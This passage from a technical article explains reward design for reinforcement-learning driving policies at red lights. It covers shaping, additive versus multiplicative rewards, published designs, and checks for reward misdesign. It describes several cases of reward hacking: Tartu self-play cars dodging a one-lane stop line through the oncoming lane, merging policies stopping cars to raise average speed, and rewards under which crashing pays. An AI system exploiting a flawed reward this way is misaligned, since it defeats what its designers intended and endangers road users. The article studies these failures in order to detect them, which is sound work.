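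For a red light, Φ could be −0.1 for each metre by which the car would overshoot the line if it braked at 3 m/s². At 14 m/s and 40 m from the line, the car can still stop in time, so Φ is 0. If it coasts to 20 m, it would overshoot by about 13 m, and Φ falls to −1.3. The policy therefore loses about 1.3 in reward well before any violation, which gives a much earlier signal that coasting was a mistake. If the car then brakes at 4.9 m/s² and stops at the line, Φ returns to 0 and the policy recovers the loss. Shaping adds the same total reward whether the car brakes early or late, so a designer who wants gentle stops still needs a comfort term.

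If the car runs the light and the episode ends there, setting the final potential to zero also returns the earlier loss at the moment of crossing. The car therefore gains a little reward just as it breaks the rule. This can look like a bug, but removing the gain would break the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The red-light penalty, which is part of the original reward, has to outweigh the benefit of crossing.

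### One red light under a sum and a product

The most common way to combine the terms is to add them. Abouelazm and colleagues cite thirteen papers that use a plain sum and nine that give each term a hand-chosen weight. The main alternative is to multiply a reward for progress by factors between 0 and 1, each of which falls when the car drives badly in some respect.

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, 42 m from a light that will stay red for another 20 seconds. In one 30-second drive, the car brakes at 3 m/s², waits, accelerates at 2 m/s² on green and covers 133 m in total. In another, it holds its speed, crosses the line on red after 3 seconds and covers 420 m. Each 14 m of progress earns one point. The additive reward subtracts 5 points for crossing on red, while the multiplicative reward scales the points by a factor that drops from 1 to 0 at the crossing and stays at 0.

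| Reward, before discounting | Car stops | Car runs the light |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 9.5 | 30 |
| Progress minus 5 for the violation | 9.5 | 25 |
| Progress times the rule factor | 9.5 | 3 |

Under the sum, progress after the crossing can offset the penalty for running the light, whereas under the product that progress adds no reward, however fast the car drives. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. Running the light returns 5.8 and stopping returns 3.0 under the sum, compared with 2.6 and 3.0 under the product. A larger penalty would make stopping score higher under the sum in this case, but the designer has to make it large enough for the longest wait and for all the other reward the car can collect.

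The product works here because the factor stays at zero after the car crosses the line. If it were zero only for the step in which the car crossed, the car would lose a tenth of a point and finish with 29.9. Ending the episode at the crossing has the same effect as keeping the factor at zero. The result also depends on the length of the drive. If the drive ended after 15 seconds, with the light still red, both cars would have earned 3 points before discounting, and only an extra penalty for the crossing would make stopping better.

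Several faults at once also lower a product more than an average. If all six quality scores are 0.9, their average is 0.9 but their product is 0.53. If five are perfect and the sixth is zero, the average is 0.83 and the product is 0. Early in training, when a policy might score 0.5 on everything, the product is about 0.016, which leaves very little reward to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep factors above zero for faults that an untrained policy cannot avoid, such as jerky control.

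Another option is to rank the aims and compare actions on the most important one first. This removes the need for weights, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that the ranking method they review needs a hand-set threshold for each aim and cannot treat two aims as equally important.

### Four published designs

The reward designs below all penalise collisions and include terms for lane position, speed and smooth driving. Chen and colleagues' MTA-RL sums its terms. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) also sums the terms in its reward for short urban routes in CARLA. CaRL and DriveRL, the teacher policy in *DriveZero*, multiply theirs.

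| Design | How the terms combine | Crossing on red | Collision | Reward for getting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTA-RL | Sum of six terms | −100, episode ends | −100 for vehicles and pedestrians, −50 for other objects; episode ends | 0.4 per waypoint, 100 at the destination |
| CORAL | Weighted sum of five terms, plus terminal rewards | −8 at full weight, episode continues | −60, episode ends | Up to 0.75 per step and 1,040 to 1,560 at the destination in the final stage |
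| CaRL | Route completion times penalty factors | −1, episode ends | −1, episode ends | 100 over the whole route |
| DriveRL | Hard penalties, plus a goal reward and a product of six scores | No term | −1, episode ends | 0.5 at the goal |

Penalty sizes can't be compared across rows. Multiplying every term in a reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, so a penalty's size matters only relative to what else the car can gain or lose.

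#### MTA-RL

Chen and colleagues combine the large penalty for running a red light or stop sign with a shaping term for the approach. Let d be the distance to the line and v the speed. Within a set stopping distance D, each step adds

−1.8 × (1 − d/D) × v/v_max

The penalty therefore grows as the car gets closer and as it drives faster. A nearly stationary car within 2 m of the line also receives a bonus of up to 1.5 per step. The same term applies to stop signs and to pedestrians who have priority.

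Chen and colleagues describe the term as a penalty for late braking, but its total hardly depends on when the car brakes. A faster car incurs a larger penalty per step but takes fewer steps to cover the same distance. Suppose D is 30 m, v_max is 10 m/s and there are ten steps a second. A car loses 27 in total whether it covers the 30 m at 10 m/s or at 5 m/s. With their discount of 0.99, it loses about 22 at 10 m/s and 18 at 5 m/s, so the slower approach is better only because of discounting. The term still gives the policy early feedback, but the comfort of the stop depends on other parts of the reward, and Chen and colleagues' smoothness term covers steering and heading but not braking.

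The stopping bonus is not potential-based, because it accumulates for as long as the car waits, so it could teach the car to prefer routes with red lights. The design also subtracts 50 from the reward and ends the episode after 50 steps without progress. Chen and colleagues describe no exemption for cars waiting at a red light, and without one the code would penalise waits of more than 50 steps.

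#### CORAL

Saleem and Kim change the weights as training proceeds through five stages of increasing difficulty, known as a curriculum. The reward at each step is

R = w₁ × mission + w₂ × route + w₃ × safety + w₄ × smoothness + w₅ × rules

Routes grow from 10–20 m in the first stage to 100–150 m in the last. The weight on traffic rules is 0 in the first two stages, then 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so running a red light carries no penalty for the first 150,000 of 500,000 training steps. This is meant to let the policy learn to steer and follow a route before it has to deal with signals. The rules term also rewards correct stops and setting off on green, and the penalty for idling does not apply at a red light.

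At full weight, a red-light violation subtracts 8 from the reward. Reaching the destination in the final stage adds 1,040 to 1,560, which is 130 to 195 times as much before discounting. A car that runs a light can still receive this reward. Raising the penalty alone would have made little difference, because the code clips the reward for each step to between −10 and 10.

After training, the policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met in eight simulated towns, or 35%. In the town where it had trained, it reached its destination in 99% of drives and ran 71 of 176 red lights. It is unlikely to have misread the lights, because it had no camera and received their colour as a direct input. The small penalty probably contributed. The lack of other traffic may have too, since running a light never led to a crash with a crossing car. The short training may also have contributed. The share of red lights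 run had fallen from 15 of 21 in the third stage to 14 of 30 in the last, and it might have fallen further with more training.

#### CaRL

Jaeger and colleagues use route completion as the only source of positive reward:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step, each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is an extra penalty when the episode ends. The factors work as follows:

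- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets the reward to 0.
- Drifting from the lane centre lowers the factor steadily, from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking.
- Speeding lowers it from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above.
- A predicted collision within one second halves it.
- Breaking all six comfort limits also halves it, and breaking fewer costs proportionally less.

The collision and comfort factors stay in effect for 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds at the ten steps a second used in training, so a brief lapse keeps reducing the reward long after it ends.

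Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. Before discounting, a car that runs a red light halfway along its route loses the remaining 50 points plus 1, while a car that runs a stop sign there loses only the 50. Near the end of the route few points remain, so the deterrent is weak. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small because a large value would penalise an untrained policy for starting to drive at all.

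#### DriveRL

The Xiaomi team's reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆ / 110)

Here h is a hard penalty, d is 1 if a hard event has just ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a single reward of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 m of the goal. The hard penalty is 1 for a collision and a base of 2, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road. The six quality scores cover crossing lane boundaries, distance from the centreline, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. As in the example above, *DriveZero* multiplies the scores so that good ones do not offset a serious fault in another.

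Each simulated drive has 110 steps, so perfect scores at every step add up to 1, and reaching the goal adds 0.5 for a total of 1.5. None of the six scores measures progress, so the goal reward is the only explicit reward for moving, and a safely parked car could in principle still receive up to 1.

Multiplying the scores also makes it hard to tell which one caused a poor reward. To help training, the Xiaomi team gives the value network eight outputs: one for hard penalties, one for the goal and one for each of the six quality scores. The code divides the product among the six quality outputs in proportion to how far each score falls short of 1. If comfort is 0.8, the centreline score is 0.9 and the rest are perfect, comfort receives two-thirds of the product and the centreline one-third. The outputs still add up to the original return, so the objective stays the same.

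The reward for the main DriveRL policy has no red-light term. In a separate experiment, the team added one and ended a drive whenever the policy ran a red light. The policy then ran a light that the recorded human driver had not run in 2.03% of scenes, down from 3.88%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan does not count red-light violations, so a policy that waits more often can lose progress points even though it behaves better. The size of the loss is uncertain because the experiment compared only one policy with the red-light term and one without.

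Jaeger and colleagues also dropped their red-light and stop-sign penalties when they trained on nuPlan. The benchmark does not count stop-sign violations, and the recorded human drivers often appear to cross on red, partly because of labeling errors. A policy can therefore achieve a leading nuPlan score even if training never penalized it for running a red light.

### Simple and detailed rewards

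The strongest evidence for a simple reward comes from a comparison of CaRL's reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA policy. Roach's reward adds terms for speed, position and orientation, and hand-written rules calculate the ideal value of each. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied the batch size, which is the number of recorded steps used for each update. They measured the driving score, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is route completion multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

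| Reward | Score with batches of 256 | Score with batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's detailed sum | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's simple reward | 21 | 38 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. The detailed reward's frequent feedback helped with small batches, but with large ones the policy learned to stand still on many routes, because a stationary car in the right place scores well on position and orientation. The simple reward benefited from larger batches, which allow many simulators to run in parallel. A policy trained with it for 300 million steps in batches of 16,384 scored 64, compared with 31 for 10 million steps in batches of 1,024. A rule-based planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73.

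Jaeger and colleagues also object that detailed rewards limit what the policy can learn, because it earns the most by matching hand-written targets even where the rules behind them are poor. They add that extra terms create shortcuts, such as waiting at green lights, which some Roach policies learned to do. These results count against Roach's reward but do not show that every detailed reward fails. The driving score also combines red-light violations with other infractions, so the comparison does not show which reward produces better stopping at signals.

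Detailed rewards are easiest to justify when training is short. CaRL's run of 300 million steps in CARLA took a week on eight high-end graphics processors, which many research groups cannot spare. Chen and colleagues report that their policy drove worse without its shaping terms. In Saleem and Kim's experiments, which used only 500,000 steps, using the final reward weights from the start cut the success rate from 99% to 72%. This result supports introducing the terms gradually, but each configuration was trained only once, and the success rate measures arrival at the destination, not obedience to signals.

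Simple rewards also need additions in practice. Jaeger and colleagues added the lane-centre factor because without it their policy ignored lanes and used any drivable surface. On nuPlan, where the drive continues even if the car finishes its route early, they had to add a constant survival bonus because, once the car had earned all its progress reward, there was no incentive to avoid a crash.

For their best nuPlan policy, they replaced the reward's factors for speed, comfort and time to collision with added terms, weighted as in the benchmark's own score, and doubled the training data. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in reactive traffic, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the extra data. In preliminary CARLA tests, the additive reward made driving worse. Progress accounts for 5 of the 16 points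 in the weighting, so a policy in CARLA can leave the car parked and still get the other 11. On nuPlan, the policy soon learns to keep moving, because each drive starts at the recorded human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit a stopped car from behind.

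## Checking the reward for behaviour it should not pay for

A designer can find some bad incentives by arithmetic before training starts. Suppose a car reaches a red light that will last another 30 seconds. Let V be the return from the road beyond the light if the car drives on at once, and C the penalty for crossing on red. Running the light is worth V − C. Waiting earns the same V but 30 seconds later, and at ten steps a second with γ at 0.99, the delay multiplies it by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Waiting therefore gives the higher return only if

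0.05V > V − C, or C > 0.95V

When the light has n steps of red left, the break-even penalty is (1 − γⁿ)V. The table gives this penalty as a share of V, assuming ten steps a second.

| Red time left | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 10 seconds | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30 seconds | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 60 seconds | 0.998 | 0.45 |

A higher γ also raises V, so it may not make the designer's task easier. If the road ahead is long and the car receives one point per second, V is about 10 with γ at 0.99 and about 100 with γ at 0.999. The break-even penalties for a 30-second wait are then 9.5 and 26. In both cases, the penalty has to exceed the discounted reward the car could have earned during the wait.

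The calculation also assumes the code detects every crossing. If it detects only half of them, the break-even penalty doubles. If the car can get past the light in a way the code never detects, no penalty is large enough.

Another option is to remove V from the choice, for example by ending the drive, so that even a small penalty is enough. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the simulator instead stops a car on the spot when it runs a red light and leaves it there as an obstacle for the others. This method also works only if the code detects the violation.

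### Eight checks on published rewards

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but defeats the reward's purpose. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that the term implies the program is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a badly written function. They propose eight checks on the reward function. A function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning. The examples in the last column apply the checks to driving, mostly to red lights.

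| Check | Sign of trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | A bonus for every step spent stopped near the line |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | Running the light returns more than waiting |
| Risk tolerance | Driving returns more than parking even with an unacceptable crash rate | One crash in six crossings is good enough |
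| Learnable loophole | A bad habit earns more than the same drive without it | The car drives around the stop line |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term | No penalty for crossing on red |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Separate penalties for a collision and for the repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until the trained car drives well | A red-light penalty tuned on one map with short waits |
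| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem | No step length or discount, so nobody can calculate the break-even penalty |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Thirteen of the 19 clearly used reward shaping. Of the ten, only one fully described its reward, discount, step length and conditions for ending a drive. Eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

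Tuning a reward by trial and error can hide a fault in it, because the designer sees only what one algorithm learned in one setting. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final policy for longer than any trial version, which may produce behaviour that never appeared during tuning.

### Parking, crashing and arriving

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays safely parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The team could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash had the higher return in seven of them. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

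The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives one point per metre of progress. On Knox and colleagues' reading, it subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for ending up fully in the wrong lane. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes after 500 m gets about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0.

The other two rewards ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would accept. If p is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking have equal returns when

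G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The reward function in a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, on crossing junctions with a limited view, subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a crash, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated that the total return is −1 for staying put until time runs out, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash halfway. By these estimates, a policy that succeeded in 83.5% of crossings and crashed in the rest, about one in six, would earn the same average return as one that never moved. With a crossing of about 20 m, that is one crash every 0.11 km.

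Under the stricter of the two rewards, the reward for driving offset the penalty for crashing at one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than those drivers manage.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, although nearly all the studies used it in training. Knox and colleagues treat the discount as an aid to learning, not as part of the goal. Discounting would not change the order for the CARLA reward. At a steady 60 km/h with γ = 0.99, the 500 m before the crash would still be worth about 158 points, against 0 for parking.

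A reward can also fail this check and still train a careful driver. Under CaRL's reward, a crash halfway returns 49 points and parking returns 0. But a policy that can already drive can get 100 points by finishing the route, so the reward still strongly favours avoiding a crash. The check matters most when the policy can't complete a drive safely and ought to refuse it. DriveRL's reward does better on the check because a parked car can collect up to 1 point, while a crash halfway returns about −0.5. Even so, driving returns more than parking on average once three in four drives succeed.

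Knox and colleagues accept that a penalty large enough to pass the check could keep an untrained policy from setting off. Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty small because of the same concern. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

A reward can also penalise waiting more than crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this problem for a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. A 2019 reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, included in Knox and colleagues' collection, has this fault. It subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, which ends the drive. If future rewards are not discounted, a car that expects to be stuck for much more than ten seconds gets a better return by crashing at once.

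*Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), from the same collection, uses a reward that subtracts 10 points and ends the drive if the car runs a red light, and adds 100 if it reaches the goal. The reward also penalises the car for deviating from a desired speed. If that speed stays at 60 km/h and no other vehicle is near, a stationary car loses about 10 points per second, as much as the penalty for running the light. Halfway along a 1 km route, the rest of the drive is worth about 325 points before discounting, so running the light scores better than waiting if the wait exceeds about 33 seconds. With the design's discount of 0.99 per step, that threshold falls to about 24 seconds. The policy could reduce the loss by lowering its desired speed first, so the calculation shows a bad incentive but doesn't prove that the trained car ran lights.

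Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money, so that the weights rest on something other than trial and error. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If running a particular light carried a one-in-a-million risk of a death, that risk alone would cost $11.60, while 30 seconds of a passenger's time at $20 an hour is worth about 17 cents. Some outcomes, such as breaking traffic law, are harder to price. Knox and colleagues note that the penalties range from fines to prison, and that what a driver is penalised leaves out the costs to everyone else.

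### Abrupt changes in larger models

A flaw in the reward may have no visible effect until a policy becomes capable enough to exploit it. To test this, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, including road traffic. They trained policies on these rewards, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the policies on the intended rewards.

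In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road, while a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The policy received the positions and speeds of its own cars and their neighbours, and set its cars' acceleration. The goal was a short average journey time, but the flawed reward increased with average speed.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. When the reward is based on the average speed of all cars, stopping one can raise it, even though that car never arrives. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all 20 to 18 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s. If the waiting car stays put and the others continue at 20 m/s, the average is 19 m/s.

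Pan and colleagues tested four flawed traffic rewards:

| Flaw in the reward | Did the intended score fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Across all four tasks, five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the intended score, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly as the networks grew. Tests on small models would have given little warning of these drops. Letting the traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely also lowered the intended score, while the flawed reward stayed about the same. In an Atari game, longer training first raised both the flawed reward and the intended score, then lowered the intended score.

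Checking that the written reward and the intended goal rise and fall together can miss such flaws. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 simulated runs per policy and found reward hacking even where it was strongly positive. A correlation measured on ordinary driving is weak evidence about unusual behaviour that the policy has not yet tried.

They also tested automatic detectors, which compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. On the merging task with the speed reward, three detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them reached 89% on a motorway bottleneck, but all three fell below 60% on at least one task. The test sets were small, with only 23 policies in the merging task.

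These simulations are a reason to repeat every check after enlarging the network, refining its controls or extending its training. They don't show that a larger driving policy will run more red lights, because none of them included traffic lights and their networks date from 2022 or earlier.

### Driving around the stop line in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen found reward hacking at traffic lights. They trained policies on a detailed map of 436 km of lanes in Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policies on a real car. Each simulated drive took place in a 200 m square with 32 vehicles, all driven by copies of the same policy (self-play). The square also contained parked vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

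The policy acted every 0.1 seconds and received the exact positions of nearby objects and the true state of each light. In half the drives, all the lights were off. In the rest, they changed at random, and each state lasted between 0.5 and 10 seconds.

The reward included these terms:

- 0.25 for reaching each waypoint, with up to eight waypoints about five seconds apart
- a penalty between 0 and 1 for touching a stop line while its light was red
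- penalties for hitting vehicles or the road edge, which grew with speed
- small terms for smooth driving, lane position, heading and forward movement

Most of the weights varied at random between vehicles, and each vehicle's policy received its own weights as inputs. Some simulated drivers therefore had a strong reason to stop on red, and others had almost none. Sisask and colleagues adopted this approach from Gigaflow, the self-play system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In that paper, lowering the red-light weight given to a trained policy made it more likely to run red lights.

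Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. They tested the networks on standard CARLA routes with the weights set to their maximum, which made the red-line penalty 1. They examined the violations of their Transformer network, which ran far more red lights than Gigaflow. Its rate was about 70 times as high on one set of routes and roughly 200 times as high on another. On the third set, Gigaflow ran no red lights.

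They then inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations by hand. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. The training code penalised a car only if it touched the line on red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The training reward did not penalise what these cars did, so the mismatch is a fault in the experiment, not reward hacking. A designer who reads only the total would conclude that the policy ignores red lights and might raise a penalty that these cars never incurred.

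In the other 16%, or about 18 cases, the policy was hacking the reward. Each stop line in the simulator covered only the lane entering the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, went around the line and drove through the red light without a penalty.

The reward terms show why a detour against the traffic could earn more reward than waiting. Waiting five seconds delays the waypoints and lowers the reward by at most about 0.25. The heading term gives a small penalty for driving against the traffic. Its weight varied between vehicles and was at most 0.0025 for half of them. The table assumes that the code measures heading relative to the lane the car is in, and that the detour takes one second.

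| Choice at a red light | Cost with a heading weight of 0.0025 | Cost at the test setting of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five seconds | Up to about 0.25 | Up to about 0.25 |
| Cross the line | 1 | 1 |
| Go round through the oncoming lane | About 0.025 | About 0.25 |

The red-line penalty was large enough to make waiting better than crossing the line. For many simulated drivers, though, the detour earned more reward than either, and a higher red-line penalty would not have changed that. The car still took the detour at the test setting, where it had little or no advantage. One possible reason is that a single network learned to drive all the vehicles, so habits that raised the reward under low weights may have carried over to high ones.

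### Stop signs without a reward

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Since yield signs are much more common in the city, Sisask and colleagues treated the line at every such sign as a yield line and attached no reward to it. They expected the policy to learn to give way in order to avoid collisions.

In CARLA, a car must stop at a stop sign even on an empty road, but the policy often drove through. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

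Sisask and colleagues also built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although it had priority. When the researchers repeated the scenes with the stop lines hidden from the policy, the yielding changed in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid collisions with copies of itself, but apparently without using the stop line to decide which car should go first.

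Collision rates would not have revealed this, since there were no collisions. The omission becomes dangerous once the car meets drivers who rely on their right of way. A designer can easily test whether a policy uses an input by hiding it and running the same scenes again, and could do this with the colour of a traffic light.

### Repairing the reward

Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that cars can no longer avoid punishment by using the oncoming lane. They have not yet reported training with it. Penalising every car inside the junction during red would also punish cars that entered legally and are still clearing it. The code could instead record the colour of the light when a car enters the junction, whichever lane it uses. Extending the stop line across the whole road would also catch cars using the oncoming lane,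 but the code would then have to ignore cars leaving the junction in the opposite direction.

Yielding is harder to define. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way correctly at a stop line, and they propose learning this from human driving.

Sisask and colleagues also propose larger networks and longer training. Gigaflow gives some support for this. They say it used a very similar red-light reward yet had few violations, with a network about ten times the size of theirs and far more simulated driving. But Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much. In their own early experiments, network size made little difference.

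More training does not reliably fix what the simulator leaves out. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play for up to 100 billion agent steps. With a simple reward, they had almost no collisions with copies of themselves, but they did worse among cars driven by a standard car-following model, and further training did not close the gap. A more complex reward produced a larger gap. The experiment measured collisions, not red-light violations, so it is only indirect evidence about the loophole in Tartu.

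### A checking procedure

Designers can run these checks together before training and again after any change to the reward, the map or the network.

The designer writes down a few sample drives and ranks them by hand before running them through the actual reward code. The code is necessary because a written description such as "penalty for running a red light" would not have shown that Tartu's stop lines covered one lane.

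The table shows this check for the earlier 30-second drive. The additive reward still gives one point per 14 m, but now subtracts 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. In the last column, the reward also penalises entering the junction on red from any lane.

| Drive, from best to worst | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 30, any lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, then goes on green | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
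| Stops and never sets off again | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs the light without a crash | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes round through the oncoming lane | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Runs the light and crashes at 15 seconds | 0 | −25 | −25 |

With a penalty of 5, the best drive has the third-highest return. Raising the penalty to 30 puts every drive in the right order except the detour, which now has the highest return by a wide margin. Only the new definition of a violation corrects the detour's ranking.

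A designer can check the penalty for running a red light by computing the break-even point, above which stopping earns more than driving on. In this example, driving on earns 30 points and stopping earns 9.5 before discounting, so the break-even penalty is 20.5. With γ at 0.99, it is only about 8.8. The designer needs the discounted figure to predict which behaviour training will favour, and the undiscounted one to judge whether the reward describes the intended goal. Both calculations should cover the longest red light and the most valuable stretch of road. The same method gives the crash rate at which driving and parking have equal returns.

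To find routes that escape the red-light penalty, a separate program can record every time a car passes through a junction against a red light, by any path, and compare the list with the penalties the reward code issued. A crossing without a penalty points to either a loophole or a difference between the two programs' definitions, and someone has to watch the recording to tell which. If the car has taken a suspicious route, the designer can edit the drive to remove only that manoeuvre and calculate the return for both versions, as Knox and colleagues recommend. A higher return for the original indicates a loophole.

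The violation count may fall only because the car has stopped driving. The designer should also record how often the car stands still with a green light and a clear road, and how many routes it completes. Toromanoff and colleagues ended a training drive if the car stopped when it was not behind an obstacle or at a red light.

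## Training in simulation and transferring the policy to cameras

Even with a well-checked reward, a policy needs a very large number of drives to learn, and many of the early ones end badly. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), by Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve, describes a car that learned to follow a lane on a real road from camera images. The car's reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over.

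That method suits a quiet lane, where the driver can correct a drifting car before it hits anything. To learn about red lights this way, the car would have to drive towards thousands of them without braking while real traffic crossed in front of it. At one approach a minute, a million approaches would take almost two years of non-stop driving. Sisask and colleagues give the same reasons for using simulators: reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, and nobody can safely collect that much on public roads.

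### Fast simulators and realistic ones

Simulators differ mainly in the observations they give the policy. The more realistic the observation, the fewer steps the simulator can run per second.

| Simulator | What the policy receives | Speed | How a red light appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as Gigaflow | Positions, speeds, lane points and light states | About 150,000 vehicle steps a second per graphics processor | An exact value |
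| Simply rendered, such as Gigapixel | Images of boxes and flat strips | About 50,000 a second on one processor | A small coloured sphere |
| Detailed or reconstructed, such as CARLA and HUGSIM | Images that resemble camera footage | Much slower | A lamp a few pixels wide |
| Learned world model | Images or internal features predicted by a network | Depends on the network | Whatever the network predicts |

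Jaeger and colleagues' week-long run in CARLA averaged about 500 steps a second on eight processors. Gigaflow runs about 1.2 million steps a second on eight processors, but that figure includes the steps of every vehicle in the scene, whereas the CARLA figure includes only one vehicle's. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that PufferDrive, an open-source abstract simulator, runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps a second as nuPlan.

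An abstract simulator runs fast because it leaves out perception. The policy can practise braking, yielding and waiting, but it never has to find a traffic light in an image. Reconstructed simulators such as HUGSIM build a three-dimensional scene from real recordings and render it from the car's current position. The images look real, but a traffic light keeps the colour it had in the recording unless someone edits the scene.

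A learned world model is a network trained to predict what happens after a given action. Some versions generate camera images, which is slow. Others predict only a compact internal summary of the scene, so the policy can practise without a simulator running at every step. Data from careful driving contain very few examples of cars running a red light, so a model trained on them may predict the consequences badly. A policy could then learn that crossing on red is harmless because the model failed to predict the crash.

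### One update of PPO

Most of the systems in this section train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each update works as follows:

1. The current policy drives in many simulated worlds at once. It draws its actions at random from a probability distribution, so it sometimes brakes a little earlier or later than usual.
2. The reward code scores every step.
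3. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and the program calculates how much better or worse each action turned out than the critic expected. The difference is called the advantage.
4. The program changes the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The program discards the recorded steps and the new policy starts driving.

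The advantage is built from one-step surprises. If V is the critic's estimate, the surprise at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose a car is coasting towards a red light and the critic estimates the value of its state at −1.0. The car coasts for another step, earns a reward of 0.1 for progress and reaches a state with an estimated value of −1.6. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the temporal-difference error is 0.1 − 1.584 + 1.0, or about −0.48. The error is negative because coasting turned out worse than the critic's estimate, even though the step earned a reward.

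The advantage adds later surprises with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At low values, training relies mostly on the critic, which may be wrong. Raising λ gives more weight to what happened in the drive, which varies by chance from one drive to the next. DriveRL, Xiaomi's teacher policy, uses 0.99 for γ and 0.95 for λ at five steps a second. A surprise three seconds (15 steps) later therefore counts for (0.99 × 0.95)¹⁵, or about 40%, of its full weight.

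To change the policy, the program compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one:

ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

where a is the action and o the observation. PPO then maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

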